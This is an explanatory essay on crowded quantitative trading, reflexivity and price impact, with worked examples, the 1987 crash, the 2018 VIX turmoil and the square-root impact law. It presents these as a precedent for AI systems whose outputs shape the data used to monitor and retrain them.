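# Crowded trading models and reflexivity as a precedent for AI systems that influence their own data

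## Trading models, price impact and three reasons a model stops working

In quantitative trading, a computer applies rules to data to decide which securities to buy and sell. Hedge funds, banks and asset managers use these rules to trade hundreds or thousands of stocks at a time. Many of the rules are based on the same well-known patterns in past prices and company accounts, so firms can end up with similar holdings without communicating. Crowding occurs when many investors hold similar positions and are likely to trade them in the same direction at the same time.

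Crowding matters because trades move prices. A firm that buys a stock pushes its price up, a hundred firms that buy it push the price up further, and all of them use the resulting prices as data for their next forecasts. In this two-way link, called reflexivity, beliefs or models about a market change the market, which then changes the beliefs or models. Reflexivity makes it hard to tell why a profitable model has started to lose money. The world may have changed, the firm's own trades may be the cause, or other firms may be trading on the same idea.

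### From a signal to a portfolio

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, studied a trading rule simple enough to work by hand. Each day the fund compares yesterday's return on every stock with the average return of the group. It buys the laggards and sells the leaders short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back cheaper. With N stocks, the weight of stock i is

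w_i = −(1/N) × (R_i − R_m)

where R_i is the stock's return yesterday and R_m is the average. Suppose that there are four stocks, that the average return was 1%, and that the fund has decided to hold $80 million of positions in all.

| Stock | Yesterday's return | Difference from average | Weight | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4% | +3 points | −0.75% | $30 million short |
| B | +2% | +1 point | −0.25% | $10 million short |
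| C | 0% | −1 point | +0.25% | $10 million long |
| D | −2% | −3 points | +0.75% | $30 million long |

The weights sum to zero and set only the relative sizes of the positions; the fund chooses the overall scale. A factor is the trait by which the rule ranks stocks, here yesterday's relative return. Khandani and Lo (2008) used five better-known factors in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, a follow-up with the same main title. Three measure value by comparing a company's book value, earnings or cash flow with its market price, and two measure momentum, in the share price and in earnings.

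The portfolio is market-neutral because its long and short sides balance. If all four stocks rise by 1%, the fund gains $400,000 on C and D and loses $400,000 on A and B. The fund makes money only when the laggards catch up with the leaders. These gains are usually small, so funds enlarge them with leverage, which is the size of an investor's positions relative to its own capital. If this fund has $10 million of capital, its leverage is 8:1. A favourable move of 0.5% in each stock then earns $400,000, or 4% of capital.

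If each stock moves 1% against the fund, the fund loses $800,000. Its capital falls to $9.2 million while its positions still total about $80 million, so leverage rises to 8.7:1. To return to 8:1, the fund must close $6.4 million of positions by selling stocks that have just fallen and buying back ones that have just risen. Those trades push prices further in the direction that caused the loss. An unwind closes the whole portfolio in the same way.

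This fund rebuilds its portfolio daily. Funds that follow slower factors spread their trades over weeks or months, since fast trading costs more. Volpati, Benzaquen and colleagues (2020), in *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding*, represent such a fund's holding on day t as a weighted sum of past signals:

holding_t = A × Σ signal_s × exp(−(t − s)/D), summed over all days s up to t

Here A sets the size of the portfolio and D, in days, sets how slowly it adjusts. The trade the strategy should send on day t is that day's holding minus the previous day's. If D = 5 and a signal switches on and stays on, with a final holding of $30 million in one stock, the fund buys about $5.4 million on the first day, $4.5 million on the second, and less each day after that. An outsider who can guess the signal and D can approximately reconstruct these trades, and two funds with similar signals and similar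 values of D will buy the same stocks on the same days.

### What a trade does to a price

Every trade is both a purchase and a sale, so "net buying" is defined by which side initiated the trade. Order flow is buyer-initiated orders minus seller-initiated orders over a period. Volpati and colleagues count a trade as a purchase if its price was above the midpoint between the best available buying and selling prices, and as a sale if it was below. Their daily trade imbalance is purchases minus sales, divided by their sum. A stock with 600 purchases and 400 sales in a day has an imbalance of +0.2.

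Liquidity is how much an investor can trade quickly without moving the price much. Suppose the four-stock fund buys its $30 million of stock D and the buying lifts the price from $50.00 to $50.25. That 0.5% increase is price impact, the movement caused by the trade itself. It is separate from the movement the fund expected, which was D's recovery against the other stocks. With half the liquidity, the same order might lift the price to $50.50. As a first approximation, impact equals λ × q, where q is the net dollar amount bought and λ is the impact per dollar, which rises as liquidity falls. Measured impact grows more slowly than the size of the order, roughly with its square root.

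λ also changes while people trade. *Radical Complexity* (Bouchaud, 2021) describes how market makers, the firms that quote prices at which they will buy and sell, widen the gap between their two quotes and offer to trade less when prices are volatile. Each order then moves the price more, which makes prices even more volatile.

Although every buyer has a seller, Bouchaud argues in the same essay that one side of a trade is crowded when its investors are more prone to act together than those on the other side. The price each of them gets then depends on how much they all trade, an effect he calls co-impact. If ten funds send the same $30 million order on the same morning, each suffers the impact of a $300 million order. Bouchaud estimates roughly that if investors withdrew $250 billion from value strategies over a year, price impact alone would cost a typical market-neutral value portfolio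 about 20%. He notes that value funds had recently reported losses in line with this estimate, but that there is no direct proof that withdrawals caused them.

### Reflexivity and performativity

In *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, the hedge-fund manager George Soros (2014) argues that people's views of a situation they take part in never match it perfectly, and that people change the situation by acting on those imperfect views. He acknowledges that economists and sociologists had already described parts of this loop between beliefs and markets under other names.

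Thinking serves two functions: a cognitive one, in which people try to understand the world and causation runs from the world to the mind, and a manipulative one, in which they try to change the world and causation runs from the mind to the world. Someone who says "it is raining" can check the statement by looking outside, because beliefs about rain don't affect the rain. But someone who says "I love you" may change the listener's feelings, and the listener's response may change the speaker's. When both functions operate at once, each depends on something the other is changing, so the facts are no longer an independent test of the belief.

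Soros distinguishes negative feedback, which brings views and reality closer together, from positive feedback, which drives them apart for as long as it lasts. In his stock market example, a company with overpriced shares issues new ones at the inflated price. This can raise its earnings per share, so the mispricing improves the earnings that the price is supposed to reflect.

He restricts reflexivity to situations with thinking participants and leaves open whether a computerized stock-trading program counts as a thinking participant. The answer matters little to a trading firm. MacKenzie (2006) points out in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, a sociologist's history of modern finance theory, that a model built into algorithms and routines can have effects even when its users doubt it or have never heard of it.

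Unlike Soros, MacKenzie also distinguishes between the directions in which a model can change its market. He calls the role of economic models as working parts of the economy "performativity". In its weakest form, practitioners use a model without altering anything. If their use does make a difference, it may make the market more like the model, which MacKenzie calls Barnesian performativity after the sociologist Barry Barnes, or less like the model, which he calls counterperformativity. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* applies the second label only when using the model itself creates the events that contradict it, which excludes an ordinary bad fit.

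One strategy can do both. The four-stock rule relies on laggards catching up. If many funds buy D and short A, their orders raise D and lower A, which improves the rule's record. When the same funds estimate their risk, they assume that they can sell near the current price and that their losses will not coincide with everyone else's. Each new fund with the same holdings makes both assumptions less accurate. After the losses of August 2007, an analyst named Rothman, whom Khandani and Lo quote, concluded that risk models had understated the danger because they did not account for quantitative managers "creating our own contagion".

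A model can make itself true only within limits. MacKenzie imagines that Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake, and that their formula, the standard method for pricing options, had given prices double or half the correct value. Traders who used it would have lost money steadily to others who exploited the error, and the formula would not have lasted. The size of the effect also varies. According to van Basshuysen's *Performative Power in Science*, it depends on a model's reach, its acceptance and its relevance to the people concerned. A rule that may leave no trace in prices when one small fund uses it may dominate some stocks on some days when two hundred funds do.

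### Dividing a price change into three parts

Ideally, MacKenzie writes, one would compare the same process with and without the model. That comparison also gives a precise meaning to the three reasons why a trading model may stop working. Take a stock that fell by 4% in a week in which a fund was selling it, and imagine two alternative weeks. In one, the fund does not trade, everyone else responds to the prices that result, and the stock falls by 3.2%. In the other, neither the fund nor the other users of similar models trade, and the stock falls by 0.5%. Then

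observed change = outside news + crowd footprint + own footprint

−4.0% = −0.5% − 2.7% − 0.8%

The own footprint is the part of the change that the fund's own model caused. It equals what happened minus what would have happened if the fund had not traded, so it includes any sales by others that the fund's selling set off. The crowd footprint is the part caused by others acting on the same or similar models, which is the difference between the two imagined weeks. Outside news is the remainder, including company results, interest rates and the ordinary trades of investors who use no such model. When the remainder changes for good, for instance because laggards in general no longer catch up, the fund faces a regime change. This is a lasting change in how the environment behaves that would have happened even without the model.

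Written in terms of orders, the same sum is approximately

price change = outside news + λ × (own net buying + crowd net buying)

with λ rising as liquidity falls. Because both groups of orders share one λ, their effects do not separate cleanly. Had the fund sold alone in a calm week, its orders might have lowered the price by 0.3% instead of 0.8%. The extra half point exists only because the crowd had already used up the liquidity, and a different order of subtraction would assign it to the crowd. Removing the fund first suits a fund that is deciding what to do, since its own orders are the only ones that it can withhold.

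A firm observes the total and its own orders, but neither of the imagined weeks, and it rarely sees who else is selling. It can therefore only estimate the three parts, whether before a model runs, while it runs or once losses have begun. Mistakes in either direction are expensive. A fund that mistakes a temporary unwind for a regime change sells at depressed prices, adds to the unwind and misses the recovery. If it then retrains, it fits its new model to price movements that it helped to cause. A fund that makes the opposite mistake keeps a model that will go on losing money.

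### Signs that distinguish the causes

Each cause tends to produce a different pattern. The entries below are clues for a firm to test against data, and all have exceptions.

| Sign | Outside news or regime change | Own footprint | Crowd footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction relative to one's own positions | No fixed relation, unless the news concerns the factor itself | Follows one's own orders: helps while the fund builds positions, hurts while it closes them | Helps while others build the same positions; in an unwind, holdings fall and shorts rise together |
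| Spread to unrelated strategies | Reaches any portfolio exposed to the same companies or economic risks | Mostly confined to the stocks that the fund trades | Strongest in portfolios that overlap most with the one being closed; the market index may barely move |
| Later reversal | Little; prices settle at a new level | Partial, after the fund stops trading | Partial, after the common selling or buying stops |
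| Volume | Often rises around an announcement | The fund's orders are a large share of trading | Unusually high in shared holdings, with no matching company news |
| Timing | Starts with the news, whether or not the fund trades | Starts and fades with the fund's own orders | Starts independently of the fund's orders, often when similar funds rebalance or cut risk |

Khandani and Lo argued that the losses of August 2007 came from an unwind. They relied on several of these signs: losses tracked the overlap between portfolios, the broad market moved little at first, and prices partly rebounded. They called the conclusion tentative because all their evidence was indirect.

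A price reversal is weaker evidence of an unwind than it looks. The four-stock rule makes money because prices overshoot and come back, and they can do so after ordinary news without any unwind. Timing is misleading when outside news starts the unwind, as when losses on loans force a fund with many kinds of investment to raise cash by selling its stocks. A price move without news doesn't prove that a crowd caused it either. According to Bouchaud, a large fraction of price jumps occur without any significant news, and he attributes them to unstable feedback such as the loop between volatility and liquidity, which can operate even if no two investors share a model. That loop can also produce a large price move on ordinary volume, because a small order is enough once liquidity has gone.

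The direction of crowding's effect depends on the type of strategy as well as on the phase. Bouchaud separates convergent strategies, such as value, whose trades narrow the gap they exploit, from divergent ones, such as momentum, whose trades widen it. A crowd entering a value strategy raises the price of existing holdings but leaves less profit for later buyers. A crowd entering a momentum strategy strengthens the trend the model was forecasting, so the crowd's price impact can be mistaken for the model's skill until the cost of trading alongside so many others consumes the profit.

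### Why the causes mix

The deeper difficulty is that a fund buys when its model forecasts a rise, and buying causes a rise. Let f be the forecast and suppose that the price would move by β × f if nobody traded on it. The fund buys an amount k × f, and other funds with the same model buy c × f. The price change is then

r = β × f + λ × (k + c) × f + other influences = [β + λ(k + c)] × f + other influences

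From a record of forecasts and returns, a fund can estimate only the sum in the square brackets. If prices rise by 0.5% on average after a forecast of 1%, the forecast may be half right and the impact negligible. Equally, the forecast may have no value and the orders may have produced the whole rise, in which case the paper profit shrinks as soon as the fund tries to sell. As more funds adopt the model, c increases and the record improves. When they abandon it, they reverse their orders and the same positions lose money. More data of the same kind will not separate the forecast's value from the impact of the orders. For that, the fund needs orders that vary for reasons unrelated to the forecast, such as trades that it withholds at random. Without them, it faces in practice the problem Soros described, that neither function of thinking has an independent variable.

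Market-wide records have the same defect. Across about 1,600 American stocks between 2011 and 2018, Volpati and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.2 between a day's trade imbalance and the same day's return. Imbalances had almost no correlation with later returns, but returns were positively correlated with later imbalances. Orders move prices, and investors also place orders in response to price changes. A fall on Monday followed by heavy selling on Tuesday is therefore equally consistent with a crowd that was reacting to news and a crowd that was already selling.

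An AI system that recommends articles, sets prices or screens applicants changes what people do, and its operator uses records of that behavior to monitor and retrain it. When its accuracy falls, the operator has to judge how much of the drop came from changes in the outside world, how much from the system itself and how much from other systems like it.

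## Before the model runs: calculating feedback from the trading rule, with the cases of 1987 and 2018

Before it trades, a firm can sometimes calculate part of the effect that it and others trading the same way will have on prices, because some trading rules fix in advance how much their users will buy or sell at each price. If a group of funds must sell whenever the market falls, the firm can calculate the size of their first sale, its likely effect on the price, and the further sale that this effect will require.

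### Loop gain

Let S be the amount, in billions of dollars, that all followers of a rule together sell for each 1% fall in the price. Let λ be the percentage by which each billion sold lowers the price. Loop gain is the further price change that the rule's trading causes per unit of the price change that triggered it:

g = S × λ

If the followers sell $3 billion per 1% fall, and each billion lowers the price by 0.2%, then g = 0.6. Bad news that lowers the price by 2% leads to sales of $6 billion, which lower it by another 1.2%. That 1.2% leads to sales of $3.6 billion and a further fall of 0.72%. Each round is 0.6 times the size of the one before, so an initial fall s grows to

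s + g·s + g²·s + … = s/(1 − g)

Here the total is 2%/(1 − 0.6) = 5%. The followers sell $15 billion in all, and their selling accounts for three of the five percentage points.

The formula can also be used to separate one firm's contribution to a fall from that of the rest of the crowd. Suppose that one firm makes $0.3 billion of the $3 billion of sales. Without it, g would be 0.54 and the total fall would be 4.35% instead of 5%. The firm's footprint is therefore 0.65 percentage points, the rest of the crowd's is 2.35, and outside news accounts for the remaining 2. A firm that counted only its own orders would get g = 0.06 and expect a fall of only 2.13%. A backtest, which is a trial of the rule on past prices, would leave out even the firm's own effect, because simulated trades don't change past prices.

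| Loop gain g | Multiplier 1/(1 − g) | Total fall after 2% of bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.9% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40% |

Near g = 1, a small error in either input causes a large error in the forecast. If λ is 0.3 instead of 0.2, g rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the same bad news produces a fall of 20% instead of 5%. Once g reaches 1, each round of selling is at least as large as the last and the sum has no finite value. The fall then ends because of something the formula leaves out, such as the followers running out of stock, other investors starting to buy heavily, or the exchange halting trading.

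The formula treats S and λ as constants, but in a fast fall λ is likely to change first. If g starts at 0.6 and liquidity drains until each billion sold lowers the price by 0.35%, g passes 1 partway through the fall. Assuming linear impact causes an error in the opposite direction, because under the square-root pattern a λ measured on small orders overstates the effect of a large one. S also falls as funds run out of assets to sell. Some rules respond to a quantity other than price, as the volume-following algorithm of May 2010 did.

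### Imitating a put option by selling as prices fall

A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price on a set date. Holding shares together with a put on them is called a protective put. The investor gains if the shares rise, and the put limits the loss if they fall. Portfolio insurance, which American pension funds took up in the 1980s, imitates a protective put without using an option. The fund keeps some of its money in cash, sells shares as the price falls and buys shares as it rises.

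Grossman (1987), in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility*, a paper that appeared two months before the crash, gives a small example. An investor has $1,000 and wants to end with at least $900. The share price starts at $10 and moves up or down by 10% twice, and cash earns no interest. Grossman's share counts imply the following holdings:

| Stage | Share price | Shares held after trading | Value of shares | Cash | Total |
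|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10.00 | 68.97 | $690 | $310 | $1,000 |
| After one rise | $11.00 | 97.18 | $1,069 | $0 | $1,069 |
| After one fall | $9.00 | 34.48 | $310 | $621 | $931 |
| After two falls | $8.10 | 34.48 | $279 | $621 | $900 |

A 10% fall makes the fund sell half of its shares, although nobody at the fund has formed a view about the company or the economy. The protection also reduces gains, so after two rises the fund has $1,176, while 100 shares would have been worth $1,210.

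The floor holds only if the fund can sell at $9. If the price drops straight from $10 to $8.10, the fund still has all 68.97 shares and ends with $869. *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (Rubinstein, 1988) names continuous prices and low transaction costs as the two preconditions that the crash undermined. Rubinstein reports that most insurance programmes stayed above their minimum returns, but many did worse than expected. MacKenzie and Bamford use the crash as their main example of counterperformativity through hedging.

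### October 1987

The Brady report, the official American account of the crash (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), cites estimates that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of assets. A typical model required a fund to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. For the insurers as a group, S was therefore at least $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion per 1% fall. Anyone who knew the insured total could have calculated in September, before the crash, that at those values g reaches 1 if each billion sold lowers the market by between 0.56% and 0.83%.

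The decline began with outside news. On Wednesday 14 October the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, and members of Congress moved to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Interest rates rose, takeover stocks collapsed, and the insurers began to sell. Most of them sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were quicker and cheaper to trade than the shares. Other traders, called index arbitrageurs, bought the cheaper futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling from Chicago's futures market to the New York Stock Exchange.

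| Date | Insurers' futures sales | Share of identified sales, excluding market makers | Change in the Dow Jones index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 October | $0.53 billion | 14% | −95 points |
| Thu 15 October | $0.97 billion | 19% | −57 points |
| Fri 16 October | $2.12 billion | 26% | −108 points |
| Mon 19 October | $4.04 billion | 43% | −508 points |
| Tue 20 October | $2.82 billion | 38% | +102 points |

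By Friday's close the market had fallen about 10%, and the insurers' models required sales of at least $12 billion, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. One adviser told a client over the weekend to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. This delay in the loop created a backlog that other professionals could see. According to the Task Force, a number of aggressive trading institutions sold ahead of the insurers, hoping to buy back at lower prices. These institutions followed no insurance model, but their orders belong in the loop, so an S that counts only the rule's users is too small.

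On Monday the Dow fell 22.6%. Besides futures, three insurers sold almost $2 billion of shares, of which a single client accounted for nearly $1.1 billion, in 13 waves. The Task Force estimates that the formulas required $20 billion to $30 billion of sales over the whole episode, far more than the insurers managed. It blames an "illusion of liquidity". Each fund had assumed that it could sell near the current price, and many had bought extra shares during the boom because they thought they were insured.

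### Was the selling large enough?

Portfolio insurance looks too small to explain the crash. The Task Force's figures imply a stock market worth about $3.2 trillion before the fall, of which insured portfolios made up 2 to 3%. From Wednesday to Monday, the insurers' recorded sales of futures and shares totaled about $10 billion, or 0.3% of the market's value, while the Dow fell 31%. If outside news accounted for 10 of those 31 points and insurance sales for the rest, each $1 billion of sales must have lowered prices by about 2%, ten times the impact in the worked example above. Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, concede that traditional models cannot explain how so little selling could cause so large a drop. *Comments on the Market Crash*, an article from six months after the crash, likewise concludes that anyone who blames a few large traders must reject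 the standard model of markets.

Two further facts count against a purely mechanical explanation. London was down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, although some American fund managers were selling there to get ahead of the rush. And the Dow steadied between 1,900 and 2,000, recovering only a fifth to a third of the points it had lost. If the insurers' price impact had caused the entire fall, more of it should have reversed once they stopped selling.

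One reply is that the insurers' sales look much larger when compared with trading volume. The total value of shares is a poor guide to how much selling the market can absorb, because most shares do not change hands in a given week. The Task Force's volume figures imply that an ordinary day's trading in New York shares and Chicago index futures came to very roughly $20 billion. The insurers sold about half that amount in four days, and their formulas called for selling at least the full amount. Kyle and Obizhaeva predict price impact from the size of an order, adjusted for the pace of trading in each market, and they find the 1987 fall consistent with the quantities sold. In what they call the flash crashes of 1987 and 2010, prices fell somewhat further than their model predicts, and they suggest that selling too quickly may have made those drops worse.

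Another reply counts other sellers along with the portfolio insurers. Black, one of the two economists behind the option formula, observed that the few very large sellers of 19 October all seemed to be using strategies that sell after a fall. He included mutual funds, whose customers withdrew money as prices dropped. In the Task Force's sample of large institutions, mutual funds sold $2.2 billion of New York shares that Monday, more than the $1.7 billion sold by portfolio insurers. Including the funds makes the feedback loop larger and portfolio insurance a smaller part of it.

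### When other investors mistake the selling for news

In Gennotte and Leland's explanation, investors who see prices fall usually can't tell whether the sellers have bad news or are following a formula, in which case the lower price is a bargain. Investors who can't tell lower their own estimate of what stocks are worth, so they buy less than they would if they knew the selling came from a formula.

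The numbers from the start of this section illustrate the mechanism in a much simpler form than the published model. An impact of 0.2% per billion dollars means that other investors buy $5 billion of stock for each 1% the price falls below their estimate of its value. If they lower that estimate by 0.4% for each 1% fall, they see a discount of only 0.6% and buy $3 billion. The rule's followers sell $3 billion for each 1% fall, so buying no longer exceeds selling. Lowering the estimate has raised g from 0.6 to 1, although the rule and its followers are unchanged.

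In Gennotte and Leland's model, prices can drop suddenly even when few investors hedge. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, an article on the website of Jacobs Levy, an investment firm critical of portfolio insurance, reports their estimate that insured assets equal to 5% of the market can set off a 30% decline if other investors are completely unaware of the insurers' intentions. In 1987 the insured share was about half that, and other investors were not completely unaware, since some traders were selling ahead of the insurers. The model shows that a small amount of hedging could cause a large decline, but it does not measure what happened that October. Leland also had a professional interest in the question, as a partner in Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates, which sold portfolio insurance.

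Grossman had seen the information problem before the crash. If investors protect themselves by buying real put options, their demand raises the price of puts. Buyers can infer from the high price that many others want protection, and some may decide to do without it. Investors with spare cash can infer that large, profitable price swings may lie ahead, so they keep money ready to buy. When investors replicate puts by trading instead, the market gets no such signal, because their plans to sell remain in private instructions until the price falls.

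In Grossman's example, nobody uses portfolio insurance half of the time and most investors use it the other half, but those who might buy in a fall cannot tell which situation they are in. They therefore set aside an average amount of money, which sits idle in the first case and is far too small in the second. Grossman adds that people can use the market's recent volatility to infer how many investors are insured, provided that the number changes slowly. That condition failed in 1987, when insured assets more than quadrupled, according to the Task Force.

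Grossman proposed that insurers announce their trades in advance. He argued that they would lose nothing by doing so, because they have no private information to protect. The broker Kidder Peabody had already begun to do this for Leland's firm under the name "sunshine trading". Grossman also proposed that exchanges publish the combined total of orders waiting to execute at lower prices. In the simplified example, an announcement stops other investors from revising their estimates of value and brings g back down from 1 to 0.6. But it also informs traders who would sell first and buy back later. Grossman's argument depends on buyers having enough notice to free up capital committed elsewhere, and the traders who spotted the backlog in October 1987 had a weekend's notice.

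### Volatility funds on 5 February 2018

Thirty years later, a smaller group of products followed a rule that outsiders could calculate almost exactly. The VIX is an index of the volatility that S&P 500 option prices imply for the coming month, and investors can trade futures on it. Several exchange-traded products, which investors buy and sell like shares, promised a fixed multiple L of the daily return on those futures. A product with L = 2 doubles the futures' daily gain or loss, while one with L = −1, called an inverse product, gains when the futures fall.

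The issuer has to restore the multiple every day. Let A be the product's assets at the start of the day and r the day's return on the futures.

1. The product starts with a position of L·A.
2. After the move, that position is worth L·A·(1 + r).
3. The product's assets have become A·(1 + L·r).
4. The position it now needs is L times those assets, or L·A·(1 + L·r).

The required trade is the position needed minus the position held:

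L·A·(1 + L·r) − L·A·(1 + r) = L(L − 1)·A·r

Suppose an inverse product has $2 billion of assets and the futures rise by 30% in a day. Its short position grows from $2 billion to $2.6 billion, and the $0.6 billion loss leaves $1.4 billion of assets. It now needs a short position of only $1.4 billion, so it must buy back $1.2 billion of futures. The formula gives the same answer: (−1) × (−2) × $2 billion × 0.3 = $1.2 billion.

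The factor L(L − 1) equals 2 for both a doubling product and an inverse one. When volatility rises, the products held by investors who bet on the rise and by those who bet against it must therefore buy at the same time. The factor is negative only when L is between 0 and 1. For example, a fund that keeps 60% of its money in stocks and 40% in cash sells a little after a rise and buys a little after a fall, which dampens price movements.

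Rebalancing also has a loop gain, because the purchase raises r. The $2 billion inverse product must buy $40 million of futures for each 1% rise. If every $100 million of buying lifted the futures by 1.5%, an invented figure, g would again be 0.6. The 30% rise would become 75%, and the product would need to buy $3 billion of futures instead of $1.2 billion and would lose three-quarters of its assets.

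On Friday 2 February 2018, strong American wage figures unsettled the stock market. On Monday the S&P 500 fell by about 4% and the VIX jumped 20 points, its largest daily rise since the crash of 1987. In *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, put the assets of four leveraged and inverse volatility products at about $4 billion at the end of 2017. If all of it had been in products with L = 2 or L = −1, their issuers would have had to buy $80 million of futures for every 1% rise in their price.

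The issuers rebalanced just before 16:15, when they published the value of their products. Other traders knew this, and BIS found signs that they had begun bidding up VIX futures at around 15:30. The higher price increased the amount the issuers had to buy. In one minute at 16:08, traders exchanged 115,862 contracts, roughly a quarter of the market, at highly inflated prices. An inverse product called XIV lost 84% of its value, and its issuer closed it under a clause that applied to losses of 80% or more.

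The pressure then reached shares, as dealers who had sold VIX futures to the issuers hedged by selling S&P 500 futures. Peaks and troughs in the VIX futures came slightly ahead of those in the stock futures. Central Bank News (2018), reporting on a BIS press briefing, compared the episode to the role of portfolio insurance in 1987.

BIS estimates that the VIX rose far more than expectations of future volatility did, and attributes most of the excess to trading within the options and futures markets. That estimate depends on a model of what investors expected. The timing is stronger evidence, because volume surged just when the rule required the issuers to trade, although volume alone does not identify the buyers. Maizels (2018), in *Is the tail wagging the dog?*, notes that measures of volatility for interest rates and currencies moved much less than the VIX, which is also consistent with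 BIS's explanation. She links only some of the VIX's rise to rebalancing, while BIS calls it a key factor.

The episode also shows that disclosure has limits. The rebalancing rule was publicly known. Traders knew the direction and hour of the coming purchases, and some used that knowledge to buy first.

### The number that is usually missing

Before it runs a rule, a firm needs four pieces of information to calculate the loop gain:

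- how much its own rule will trade after each price move;
- how far a given amount of trading moves the price, in calm markets and in stressed ones;
- how much money other firms manage with the same or a similar rule;
- whether outsiders will buy against those trades, mistake them for news, or trade ahead of them.

The firm knows its own rule and can estimate price impact, at least for orders of the size it normally sends, but it usually doesn't know how much others will trade. In 2018 outsiders could approximate that amount from the products' size and stated multiples. In 1987 even the Task Force, which had access to trading records after the event, could only estimate insured assets to within a range whose top was 50% higher than its bottom. Most trading models leave no public trace of their users.

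The forecast depends heavily on how much other followers sell. The firm in the earlier example sells $0.3 billion per 1% fall, and each billion sold moves the price by 0.2%. If other followers sell $1 billion per 1% fall, g is 0.26 and a 2% fall becomes 2.7%. If they sell $4 billion, g is 0.86 and the same fall becomes about 14%. The firm can still use its estimate of λ to calculate how much selling would make the loop unstable. Here g reaches 1 when all followers together sell $5 billion per 1% fall, of which the others account for $4.7 billion. Unless the firm has evidence that the others would sell less than that, it has no basis for assuming that a fall will die out.

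## Measuring one's own effect on prices

The loop-gain calculation treated the price impact of each dollar traded as known. A firm has to estimate it from its own trading records, which also contain price changes that would have happened even if the firm had not traded.

### Metaorders and the square-root law

A fund that decides to buy 100,000 shares rarely sends a single order, because only a few shares are on offer at the best price at any moment. It splits the purchase into many small trades over hours or days. The whole purchase is called a metaorder. It is the right unit for measuring impact because each small trade is made at a price that the earlier ones have already moved.

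The average impact of a metaorder follows an approximate rule called the square-root law:

I = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Here I is the percentage change in price from the start to the end of the metaorder, in the direction of the trade. Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, V is the number the whole market trades in a day, and σ is the stock's daily volatility, the typical size of a day's price change. Y is a constant of roughly 1 that has to be estimated from data.

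With Y = 1 and σ = 2%, buying 1% of a day's volume raises the price by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. Buying 10% raises it by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.63%. An order ten times as large has only about three times the impact, and the first quarter of any order causes half of its total impact. The fund's average purchase price exceeds the starting price by two-thirds of the total impact I, which is 0.42% for the larger order. Under this law, the impact per dollar, λ, halves when the order quadruples.

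The law applies to orderly trading. *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer, 2012) gives 20% of volume as a typical upper limit for Q and requires the fund to trade slowly enough for other investors to replace the orders it uses up. Faster selling drains liquidity, and the impact can then be much larger than the formula predicts. A formula fitted to calm weeks would therefore miss much of a fund's impact during an unwind.

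A firm can barely detect the effect of a single order, because an impact of 0.2% is small compared with a typical daily price change of 2%. Even with unbiased records, the firm would need about 1,600 such orders to estimate their average impact to within 0.1 percentage points.

### Evidence for the law

The most complete test is Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks*, which used the records of every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019, including codes for the servers that sent them. Sato and Kanazawa grouped the servers into traders and counted each trader's unbroken run of purchases or sales within a day as one metaorder. For example, a trader who buys 10, 10, 1 and 5 shares and then sells 3 has completed a metaorder of 26 shares.

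The power of Q/V that best fitted the price changes averaged 0.489 across 2,299 samples of liquid stocks and 0.493 across 1,293 active traders. A power of 1 would mean that impact is proportional to size, and a power of 0.5 would mean that it is proportional to the square root of size. Earlier studies, many of which relied on the orders of a single institution, had reported powers between 0.4 and 0.7.

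The results for individual traders help show whether orders cause price changes at all. In *What the Tokyo data cornucopia reveals about market impact*, Bouchaud describes how price changes could grow with the square root of order size even if orders had no effect on prices. A trader might buy more shares when a forecast covers a longer period. Because the size of price changes grows with the square root of time, larger purchases would then coincide with larger price changes in a square-root pattern. He argues that if this were the explanation, the pattern would depend on how well informed a trader is. In Tokyo it held for traders of all kinds, so he concludes that the orders themselves move prices.

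That conclusion rests on how similar the traders' results were, since the records do not show who had useful information. Sato and Kanazawa also excluded days when a stock reached its price limit or the exchange halted trading, so a firm in a crisis can rely less on their evidence.

The constant Y is less settled than the square root. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, studied 178 days of trading in Apple shares and estimated Y at 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. At 0.34, buying 1% of volume would move the price by 0.07% instead of 0.2%. This is a rough estimate for one stock, because Vasaikar had to guess which anonymous trades belonged to the same metaorder. Y also depends on how volatility is defined. Sato and Kanazawa used the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, which is usually larger than the standard deviation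 of daily returns. A firm that combines their Y with a different measure of σ will miscalculate its impact.

Some researchers question the law's form or its explanation. *Beyond the square root* (2014) presents evidence for a logarithmic curve, which flattens more than a square root as orders grow. *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) describes the law as well established but its causes as unsettled, and *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) disputes one proposed derivation. A firm can use the formula without knowing why it works, but then it has no theory to predict when the formula will fail.

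### What remains after trading stops

Once a fund stops buying, part of its impact reverses. *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2019) tracks prices after about 8 million metaorders in American stocks. The average impact fell to about two-thirds of its peak by the close of the same day and to about one-third after several weeks. An order that raised the price by 0.63% would thus leave it about 0.42% higher at the close and 0.21% higher several weeks later.

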